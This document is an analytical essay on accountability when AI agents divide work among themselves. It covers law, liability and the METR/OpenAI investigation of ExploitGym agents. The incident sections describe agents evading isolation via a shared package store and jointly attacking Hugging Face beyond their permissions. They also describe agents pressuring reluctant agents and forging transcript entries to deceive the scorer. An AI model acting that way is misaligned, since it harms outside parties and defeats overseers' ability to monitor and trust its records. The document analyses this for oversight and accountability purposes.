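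People outside a company cannot see how training affects the way its model delegates, and the company itself may not know. When OpenAI reviewed old training runs after the incident, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised ways to communicate even though the collaboration tool was off. It believes they had generalised from training with the tool, where working together had helped.

### How the agents divided the work

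In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In the test, each agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some found they could leave messages in a store of software packages that all the agents used.

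METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what followed. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised board in five days. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly because they hoped to learn how the test's scorer worked.

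OpenAI had given each agent its own task and had not assigned any of them to work together, so no authorised rule covered work between agents. The board began when one agent asked for help on a task it had found impossible. Ten hours later, an agent with the same task and a much larger computing budget arrived. The first agent shared its notes, and the second began assigning work to others. It sent hundreds of assignments, about 10% of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to other agents. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had at some point received work that traced back to this coordinator. The coordinator was influential but didn't control the board, since most assignments came from other agents.

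Some of the choices followed a rough rule. The coordinator appointed recruiters to find agents for experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. The recruiters looked for agents with little budget left, which had the least to lose. They also pressured agents that believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway. One such agent had promised to take part and then tried to delay. It had earlier reasoned, "We should obey collective", and it seems to have gone ahead with the experiment.

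METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The system listed a direct assignment or a division of labour as a motive for 25 agents, and getting information about the scorer as a motive for 97. METR didn't check these labels closely, but they suggest that most agents joined without being assigned, because the attack seemed useful to them.

The agents also developed conventions for managing shared work. An agent could "own" a file or a job, post HOLD to make others wait, or post VETO to stop a proposal. In one case, a shared file and its owner both disappeared. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to upload it because only the owner was supposed to write to that file. It looked up how the group had handled an earlier case, announced a countdown, and uploaded the copy when no one posted a veto. The owner later returned and thanked it.

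These conventions bound only the agents that chose to follow them. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for vetoes and then went ahead. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because it doubted it was allowed to attack Hugging Face. Another agent then posted GO and set a six-minute deadline. Elsewhere on the board, an agent complained that another had ignored its requests to pause.

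Anyone could post under any name, which also caused trouble. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally impersonated another, some agents began to sign their messages with cryptographic keys. At least 19 posted keys, and they sent 429 signed messages that day. A signature showed that a message came from whoever had first claimed the name. Unlike the delegation credentials that Ramil and colleagues propose, it didn't connect the agent to a person who had authorised that agent to assign work.

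### How investigators reconstructed the assignments

The agents had created an allocation record by accident. To give each other work, they had to post messages on a board that others could read, stating who was asking whom for what. OpenAI gave METR a copy of the board, from which METR recovered about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. OpenAI also supplied about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

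The investigators needed both the board messages and the transcripts. The messages contained the assignments, and the transcripts showed which agent had written each message, which had read it and what each did next. To test how complete the transcripts were, METR randomly sampled 100 messages and looked for the action that had produced each one. It concluded that the agents whose transcripts it had were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, though many of the transcripts had small gaps.

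At first METR had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The word PHASEONE appeared repeatedly, and the investigators thought it referred to a phase of a joint project. They didn't learn until their third visit, when they had the larger set of transcripts, that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the coordinator. Chen and colleagues found that full records help automated methods trace failures, and in this case they also helped human investigators.

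METR had three people on site for six days, too little time to read all the transcripts. If the transcripts averaged only a million tokens, and many were several times longer, one person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years. METR delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that about 5% of the agents in the attack had run on. The analysis agents often managed subagents of their own, and METR spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. The agents missed a large amount of data for one early chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. METR didn't catch some of these errors for some time and expects that others remain.

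The agents under investigation had also tampered with the evidence. They wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts, so they developed a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. METR found such false entries in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. All were small and obvious tests, but METR can't rule out subtler false entries. OpenAI's technical report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may concern different logs, but an auditor would want to know which logs each one covers. In the refund shop, storing the allocation record where the agents can't write to it would guard against similar tampering.

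### What the records couldn't establish

The investigators never found out why many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July. They also couldn't determine how much the division of labour had helped. METR believes the group reached milestones that no single agent would have reached, but says some of the coordination may only have distracted the agents from their goals.

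METR also could not establish why agents accepted work from strangers. An OpenAI researcher pointed out that the company had trained them to collaborate in some settings, but OpenAI and METR had agreed to exclude the behaviour's origins in training and the adequacy of OpenAI's safeguards from the investigation. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact the report, though METR says the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions except what it notes. METR admits that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about the text, but it stands by its findings. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the behaviour, which could take weeks or months.

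According to OpenAI, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Impossible tasks therefore probably drove agents to look for help. But agents given more computing effort were also more likely to join the board, and an agent with a hopeless task has reason to work longer, so the figures don't separate the effect of impossible tasks from that of computing effort.

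A single incident also offers no comparison with agents that had an authorised allocation rule. Such a rule might have changed nothing, since these agents were already ignoring the limits set for them. The case shows that agents can build a working division of labour without authorisation, and that investigators can reconstruct much of it if the messages survive. Estimating how often this happens would require data from many runs.

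### Who answered for the attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July, after its monitoring had raised an alarm. It found login credentials for Hugging Face among the files the agents had left behind, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. Hugging Face had also seen the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. The two companies identified the source by comparing what each had found.

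OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July and said that its Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, would oversee a review. The organisation came forward, but it is harder to say which people within it were responsible.

Under Naumov and Tao's definition, probably none of the 700 agents was responsible for the attack, because the others could have continued without that agent. Whoever approved the restart of the tests on 7 July could have prevented the attack by refusing. Ignorance may excuse that person, but others at OpenAI knew more. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using an earlier message board, and had also seen instances of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to a security alert traced it to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using such a board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop. Yet according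 to OpenAI, the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't know about the board or understand its significance.

Thompson's problem of many hands applies here to the humans involved. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It identifies the people involved by function, such as "on-call response staff", not by name.

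OpenAI's remedy is largely a rule for allocating tasks to people. The company plans to specify which teams must respond to misbehaving agents and who may pause the work, isolate systems, notify outsiders and approve a restart. When a serious alert arrives, on-call staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An investigator could later check whether they followed this rule.

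When OpenAI came forward, it was less clear what consequences it would face from outside the company. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and that it was not known whether it would withdraw its complaint. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Intent is relevant to blame, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the damage.

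### When approvals outnumber what people can check

The person who approved the restart had the authority to decide but perhaps not the knowledge to decide well. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, argue that authority and understanding unavoidably separate when agents produce decisions faster than people can check them. They define a responsibility vacuum as a case where a decision takes effect and nobody has both the authority to make it and the capacity to understand it. Capacity means enough time, attention and access to the evidence to work out what the decision does and how it could go wrong. The restart fits this definition only loosely, because it was a single decision and the missing knowledge was available elsewhere in the company.

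Romanchuk and Bondar's main example is software development, where agents write code, automated tests run, and a person approves each change. If the number of decisions that need approval per hour (G) is no more than the number a reviewer can properly check (H), she can understand what she approves. Once G exceeds H by some factor τ, she has too little time to check any of them properly and approves whatever passed the tests. Romanchuk and Bondar describe this change as sudden rather than gradual. They don't measure τ and say their argument requires only that it exists.

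If something goes wrong, the reviewer points to the tests, which may have relied on the agent's own report that its work was fine. In the schematic example, the orchestrator counts a job as complete if the output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open and the agent has confirmed twice. Every part worked as designed, but none of them examined the work. The log records the same approval whether the reviewer studied the change or only glanced at the test results. A shop could reduce that problem by also recording whether the person approving an invoice opened it and for how long.

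A clerk who has to approve 400 refunds an hour has nine seconds for each, which is enough to see that every box is ticked but not to compare a claim with an invoice. If a proper check takes three minutes, H is 20, and the shop would need 20 clerks.

She could instead check 20 refunds properly and leave the other 380 alone. She would then understand 5% of the refunds, or 2.5% if their number doubled, which is a gradual decline with no sudden threshold. The sudden collapse comes from requiring her to sign all 400. The shop can change that requirement, which is one of the conditions Romanchuk and Bondar state for their result.

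If she picks the 20 at random, she learns more about the system than about any one refund. Suppose 2% of refunds are wrong, or eight an hour. She has a 33% chance of finding at least one in an hour and a 96% chance in an eight-hour day. If a new version of the reading agent raised the error rate to 10%, she would expect about 16 errors in the day's sample of 160 instead of three, and would notice. She could reasonably answer for the error rate but not for each wrong refund, because 95% of them would still go out unchecked.

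The shop could also give her fewer decisions. A program could compare each payment with the claim and the invoice and send her only the mismatches. If there were 16 an hour, half of them false alarms, she would need 48 minutes to check them all. Romanchuk and Bondar warn that extra automated checks can make matters worse because reviewers rely on the results and stop reading the evidence. They cite earlier research on automation for this but have no measurements of their own. Their warning applies if the program adds another tick to all 400 forms, but less so if it removes 384 of them from her review. In that case, somebody must answer for the program.

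That leads to the option they call ownership at the level of a batch or system. The operations manager could own the class "refunds up to $250". She would approve the allocation rule and the program's checks once for each version, after seeing test results, and review a sample every week. She could understand those few decisions and would have the authority to make them. An open allocation rule helps because it defines which claims belong to the class. If a model classifies claims as "routine" case by case, the manager can't know what she has agreed to own.

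Romanchuk and Bondar accept this option but note that the owner takes on the combined risk of many decisions she never saw. They also say a company could limit the number of decisions and lose some speed, or let the system decide and treat the results as the organisation's liability. Their argument applies where a company insists on individual approval and lets volume grow without limit, so it gives no reason to think that every busy system has a vacuum. Their examples are schematic.

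### What surveys say about ownership

Surveys can suggest whether workers know who is responsible for such decisions. ITPro's *How the rise of the AI ‘agent boss’ is reshaping accountability* reports that Asana, which sells work management software, surveyed 2,025 knowledge workers in the US and the UK in 2025. A third said they had no idea whom to contact when an AI-related issue arose. The margin of error for a random sample of that size would be about two percentage points. The question's wording creates more doubt because ITPro doesn't quote it, and an "issue" could range from a forgotten password to an agent paying the wrong customer.

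ITPro reports that six in ten workers who manage AI agents said "confidently wrong outputs" made their jobs harder, but it doesn't say how many such workers there were.

Wharton's 2025 report on AI adoption found that a third of enterprises have no individual role accountable for AI, and ITPro treats this as support for Asana's finding. The two figures measure different things, however, because a firm's staff may not know that it has a chief AI officer, and a firm without one can still tell every team whom to call about its own agents.

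Neither figure shows that unclear ownership causes mistakes or makes them harder to correct. Firms may appoint someone accountable because they already have many AI problems, in which case accountable roles would be associated with more problems. To test for a causal effect, a survey would have to follow firms before and after such an appointment and compare them with similar firms that made none. As far as ITPro reports, neither survey covered how agents divide work among themselves.

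Records of what people do with AI can be more informative than their opinions. ITPro also describes a ten-month trial by the security firm eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. The 45 security analysts in the trial asked GPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, mostly about routine work such as interpreting technical data. They requested an explicit recommendation in only 4% of the questions, so they seem to have kept the decisions for themselves. But each analyst asked only about seven questions a month on average. At that rate an analyst has time to check every answer, unlike the clerk with 400 refunds an hour.

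## What law and official guidance require

A legislature that wants to hold companies accountable for their AI agents can make them disclose the rule that assigns the work, make them record how they apply it, or leave both to the companies and decide only who pays for harm. Neither the EU's AI Act nor recent laws in California and Illinois require a company to publish its rule for dividing work among AI agents. The EU does require something close to that when software assigns work to people.

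### What platforms must tell their workers

The relevant law is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive. It covers companies, such as delivery apps, that organise paid work online using automated systems. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law.

A platform must disclose that it uses an automated system, which kinds of decision the system makes or supports, and which data and main parameters it takes into account. It must also explain how important those parameters are relative to one another and how a worker's own data or behaviour affects the result. The decisions covered include who gets which job and what it pays. Different people receive different amounts of detail:

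| Recipient | What the platform must provide | When |
|---|---|---|
| People doing the work | A concise account of the systems that directly affect them, with full detail on request | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | Full detail on all relevant systems | Before use, before such changes, and on request |
| National authorities | Full detail on all relevant systems | On request |
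| Job applicants | A concise account of the systems used to select them | Before selection starts |

The platform doesn't have to tell its customers or the public anything.

The main parameters and their relative importance may not be enough to recompute an assignment. Suppose an app scores couriers from 0 to 1 on closeness, customer rating and the share of offers they accept. Courier A scores 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, and courier B scores 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, A wins by 0.74 to 0.72. With weights of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, B wins by 0.78 to 0.66. Under either set of weights, the app's operator could truthfully tell couriers that closeness matters most, then rating, then acceptance. If disclosing that order is enough to satisfy the directive, couriers will know what to improve but won't be able to check who should have got a particular job.

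The directive gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system takes or supports, and access to a contact person with the authority to discuss it. If a worker requests a review, the platform has two weeks to reply in writing. Courts can order a platform to hand over relevant evidence, including confidential material. The directive has no general duty to log every assignment, but a platform has good reason to do so because it must be able to explain any of them.

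Staff who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform can't dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This is a sensible protection against the moral crumple zone, where people are blamed for the failures of a system they had little control over.

Much of the directive doesn't carry over to AI agents. It gives rights to the people who do the work because assignments determine their income and hours. An agent has no income to protect, and if it gets fewer jobs, only its owner is likely to object. The people with the strongest reason to inspect an agent system's allocation rule are those harmed by the system's mistakes, but the directive gives a platform's customers no right to see the platform's rule. A similar law for agents would need to give rights to different people.

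The directive also assumes that someone can list a system's main parameters. A router that assigns work by score has such parameters, but a language model that assigns work case by case may not. A platform that used such a model to assign couriers would still have to tell them which factors mattered, and it might have to run experiments to identify those factors.

The provisions on intermediaries would be easier to adapt. A courier hired through another firm must get the same protection as one hired directly. Where appropriate, that protection comes through joint and several liability, which lets a claimant recover the full loss from any liable party. The platform must also tell authorities and representatives which intermediaries it contracts with. A similar list of the vendors behind an orchestrator's agents would give an investigator a starting point.

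### Logs and documents under the AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Annex III includes software that allocates tasks to workers based on their behaviour or personal traits, but has no matching entry for software that allocates tasks to other software. The refund system is therefore probably not high-risk. If the shop used a similar team of agents to screen job applicants, with an orchestrator that sent some applications to a cheap agent and others to an expensive one, that system would be high-risk.

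The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties, partly because the technical standards were late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to those under Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are subject to the duties only after a significant change to their design, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It's unclear whether replacing one agent in a team would count as a significant change.

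The European Commission's text of *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These are events relevant to identifying risks or substantial modifications, monitoring by the provider after sale, and monitoring by the deployer during use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the inputs that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

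The article therefore doesn't mention handovers, candidate agents or versions of an allocation rule. The shop could argue that it need only log when each application came in and what the system decided. A regulator could reply that if the cheaper agent wrongly rejects more applicants than the expensive one, nobody can monitor that risk without knowing which agent handled each application. The regulator's reading seems better, but the text doesn't settle the question. A draft European standard on logging, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026), groups events under much the same purposes as the Act. The final version could settle the question by naming handovers.

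Providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. An applicant who complains in the eighth month may find that the record of her assignment has been deleted, unless another law required them to keep it longer.

The Act's documentation duties come closer to requiring disclosure of the allocation rule. Before a high-risk system goes on the market, its provider must prepare technical documents that describe the system's general logic and main design choices. These would seem to include a rule that determines which agent screens an applicant. But the documents are for regulators. Deployers get instructions for use, which must cover the system's limitations and how to collect and interpret its logs. Applicants get neither the technical documents nor the instructions.

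The Act also requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it, which includes understanding its limits, overriding its output and stopping it. A recruiter could satisfy this by reviewing the final recommendation without knowing that several agents had produced it. She would oversee the system better if she could see that an application had gone to the cheap agent, and why.

### Providers, deployers and a chain of agents

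The Act divides duties mainly between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If the shop builds the screening system for its own use, it is both. If it buys the whole system from a vendor, the vendor is the provider and the shop is the deployer. The shop can still become a provider if it substantially modifies the system.

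Article 25 requires providers and the firms that supply them with parts to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to comply. The omnibus added this duty to those that can lead to fines. A shop that rents its reading agent from a vendor could use the agreement to demand logs of what the agent received and returned.

This works if the shop knows its suppliers. An orchestrator that picks agents from an open market might choose one whose owner has no agreement with the shop. The shop could prevent this by limiting the orchestrator to vendors that have signed one. That restriction is itself an allocation rule and is easy to publish and check, but it keeps the shop from using a better agent until that agent's vendor has signed. The Commission has to issue guidelines on Article 25 and on the duties of deployers, and could use them to explain what a provider should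 do when the supplier changes with each task.

Solozobov argues that rules like the AI Act's were written for systems with identifiable decision points and decision-makers, and that evidence is fragmented when agents pass work through different companies' interfaces. He compares four kinds of system and finds that a rule-based engine supplies five of the six kinds of evidence he considers necessary just by working as designed, while agentic systems supply none. He made this comparison on paper, and his finding about agentic systems is too pessimistic for a system whose orchestrator writes a full allocation record. But someone has to choose to keep that record, and Article 12 doesn't clearly require it.

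Supervision may be divided too. With some exceptions, the Commission's AI Office has sole authority over a system if the same company or corporate group developed both the system and its underlying general-purpose model. National authorities supervise most others. An inquiry into one rejected applicant could therefore involve the AI Office for a model developer's own agent and a national authority for the shop's orchestrator. The omnibus mentions "Agentic AI", but as an example in a list of codes for the kinds of system an assessment body is qualified to check.

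### Liability in California and audits in Illinois

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (*Civil Code section 1714.46*). It doesn't require disclosure or records. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition narrow. The defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or present evidence that someone else was at fault.

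Suppose a customer asks the refund shop whether her cracked lamp, an L20, is safe to use. The orchestrator, which the shop bought from firm X, picks an advice agent from firm Y. That agent asks firm Z's agent for the L20's specifications. In Z's catalogue, L20 is a different lamp with better insulation. The advice agent tells the customer that her lamp is safe, and she gets an electric shock. Each agent gave a reasonable answer to the question it received, so none made an obvious mistake.

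Under the wording of AB 316, the shop and X, Y and Z would all lose the defence in a case like this, because the shop used AI and the other three developed it. Srinivasan, a master's student in law, took a different view on the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog in June 2026, writing that the statute doesn't specify which company loses the defence. The statute does leave open how to divide the fault. It also gives each firm a reason to blame the others, and a firm with good records will be better able to do so.

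Illinois requires audits, but for a different kind of risk. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Large frontier developers are companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the act on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

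The auditor checks whether the company follows the Act's transparency rules and its own published framework for catastrophic risks. These risks are certain incidents that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Act does not apply to a refund shop, and it does not require auditors to examine how agents divide work. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but the Act gives victims no right to sue.

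Its audit procedure could still be a useful model. The auditor can see unredacted documents, while the public gets a summary and a redacted report. A vendor with a secret routing formula could show it to an auditor on the same terms. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The auditor must also assess in the report whether the company has designated senior staff to carry out its framework and given them enough power. This resembles Thompson's proposal to name the people who oversee an organisation's design.

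### Standards for agents

Official work on agents has so far concentrated on identity. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. Srinivasan reports that agent identity and authentication are a core research priority of the initiative, and that a NIST concept paper describes how existing identity-management standards could be adapted to systems with many agents. A record of a delegated task is of little use if nobody can tell whose agent received it, but a verified identity doesn't show why the orchestrator chose that agent.

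Singapore launched its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. Srinivasan describes it as the first government framework specifically for agentic systems and takes it as a sign that regulators have noticed the problem. Like NIST's work, it is guidance, so companies are not legally required to follow it.

She also points to OpenTelemetry, a project that has published standards for logging agents' actions and tool calls. A government could require companies to use such a standard, but it would first have to check what the logs contain. In Zhu and Pu's tests, logs limited to the fields of two common monitoring standards almost never showed where a fault began.

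| Instrument | Must the company disclose the rule? | Must it record how it applied the rule? | Who faces consequences? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform Work Directive | Main parameters, to workers, representatives and authorities | Not expressly, but it must explain its decisions | The platform | National laws due by 2 December 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Arguably to regulators, in technical documents | It must log relevant events, which may include handovers | Providers, deployers and some suppliers, through fines | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
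| AB 316 | No | No | Whoever is liable under other law, without the autonomy defence | 1 January 2026 |
| SB 315 | No | No | Large frontier developers, through civil penalties | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| NIST and Singapore | No binding duty | No binding duty | Nobody | Both launched in early 2026 |

### Three doctrines and the electric shock

The injured customer would have to rely on general liability law. Srinivasan argues that three of its doctrines are hard to apply when one company's agent chooses another company's agent at run time.

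Under the component-parts doctrine in product liability law, if someone builds a sound component into a dangerous product, the assembler is generally liable for the product and the component's maker is not. Srinivasan observes that the doctrine assumes fixed components chosen in advance. Firm X's orchestrator combined the advice agent and the catalogue agent in a second or two, and nobody at X had chosen either. A court would have to decide whether X still counts as the assembler.

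There is a reasonable case that it was. X designed the procedure that chose Y, even though it didn't choose Y itself. If the procedure was "use the cheapest agent that claims to know about lamps", the customer could argue that the design was defective whichever agent was picked. She would need to see the rule to make that argument. X could reply that the shop had changed the settings, and the allocation record would show whether it had. The court might also have to decide whether software that gives advice is a product.

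Respondeat superior makes an employer liable for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even wrongs that no manager authorised. A delivery company can be liable for a driver's careless turn even if it had forbidden the turn. Srinivasan overstates the doctrine's requirements by saying that it needs a principal who authorised the agent's specific actions, and so concludes that the chain of authority breaks when software crosses from one company to another.

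The more serious difficulty is that the doctrine concerns people who work for someone, and courts have usually treated software as a tool. The question would then be whether the shop was careless in using it. Even if a court treated the advice agent like a worker, the agent would look more like an outside contractor than an employee, and those who hire contractors are generally not liable for the contractors' mistakes.

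Joint liability applies when several wrongdoers contribute to one injury. It suits the customer because she suffered a single shock that can't sensibly be divided among the companies. But she still has to show that each defendant did something wrong that contributed to the shock. Without a record of what passed between the agents, she might not find out that Z was involved, let alone that its L20 was a different lamp. Srinivasan calls this lack of traceability the crux of the problem.

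Courts have sometimes helped people in this position. In *Summers v. Tice*, a California case from 1948, two hunters carelessly fired in the direction of a third man, who couldn't prove whose shot had hit his eye. The court made each hunter liable unless he could show that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, so the customer can't easily use that precedent if she doesn't know whether X, Y or Z was careless.

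### Tracing every handover or making one company pay

Srinivasan proposes that regulators require a log of every handover between agents, recording which agent acted, its instructions, its outputs and its developer. She also wants standard agent identities and a statutory rule for dividing liability. In the lamp case, the log would show that Y's agent sent "L20" to Z's agent and got the wrong specifications back.

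The log would be less useful for judging the orchestrator. Srinivasan's list has no field for the rule, its version, the other agents available or the evidence of their ability. The customer could see that the orchestrator chose Y's agent but not whether a better one was available. Adding those fields would take few resources compared with logging the instructions and outputs.

The alternative is to make whoever deployed the orchestrator, here the shop, pay and let it recover the money from X, Y or Z if it can. The customer would then need to prove only that the shop's system gave her the advice and that following it hurt her, which she could do with a copy of the chat. By contrast, reconstructing what the agents did in the Hugging Face incident cost far more than most injury claims are worth.

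This lets her avoid the tracing only if the shop is liable without proof of fault. If she has to show that the shop was careless, she still has to find out what it knew about the orchestrator and why it allowed unknown agents to give safety advice.

Liability would also give the shop a reason to keep records, but perhaps not a strong enough one. Suppose it handles 100,000 questions a year and full records cost one cent per question, or $1,000 a year. If another company is to blame for a $30,000 claim once every ten years, records that let the shop recover the money are worth $3,000 a year, and the shop will keep them. If this happens only once every fifty years, the records are worth $600 a year, and the shop won't keep them. They might also have helped Y and Z fix the mismatch between their catalogues before it hurt someone else's customers, but the shop has no reason to count that benefit.

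The rule would work badly if the shop couldn't pay. A small shop might go bankrupt after one serious injury, and the customer would then have to trace the chain after all. Compulsory insurance would help. The rule would also be harsh on an individual who uses a personal agent to book a plumber and doesn't know that it has hired four other agents. In her case, it makes more sense to hold the company that built the orchestrator liable.

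Srinivasan suggests, among other options, that the law could presume the orchestrator's developer bears primary responsibility unless the developer proves otherwise. To escape liability, the developer would need records showing that the fault lay elsewhere, so missing records would hurt the developer, who could have kept them, rather than the victim. But a developer may not control how its customers set up the orchestrator. If the shop had removed a setting that kept safety questions away from unapproved agents, the developer would need evidence of that change, and the shop might have the only copy.

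For compensating victims, it therefore seems better to start with liability for a business that deploys an orchestrator, and for the developer when the user is a consumer. This would work like the liability firebreak, but would apply even without a contract. A logging mandate could then be narrower than the one Srinivasan proposes, because the shop would be liable to the customer whichever of its own agents failed. Handovers between companies matter most for dividing the compensation, and a law could require both sides to keep a matching record of each. Records of the shop's internal handovers would still help prevent future accidents, and regulators could require them where mistakes are especially dangerous.
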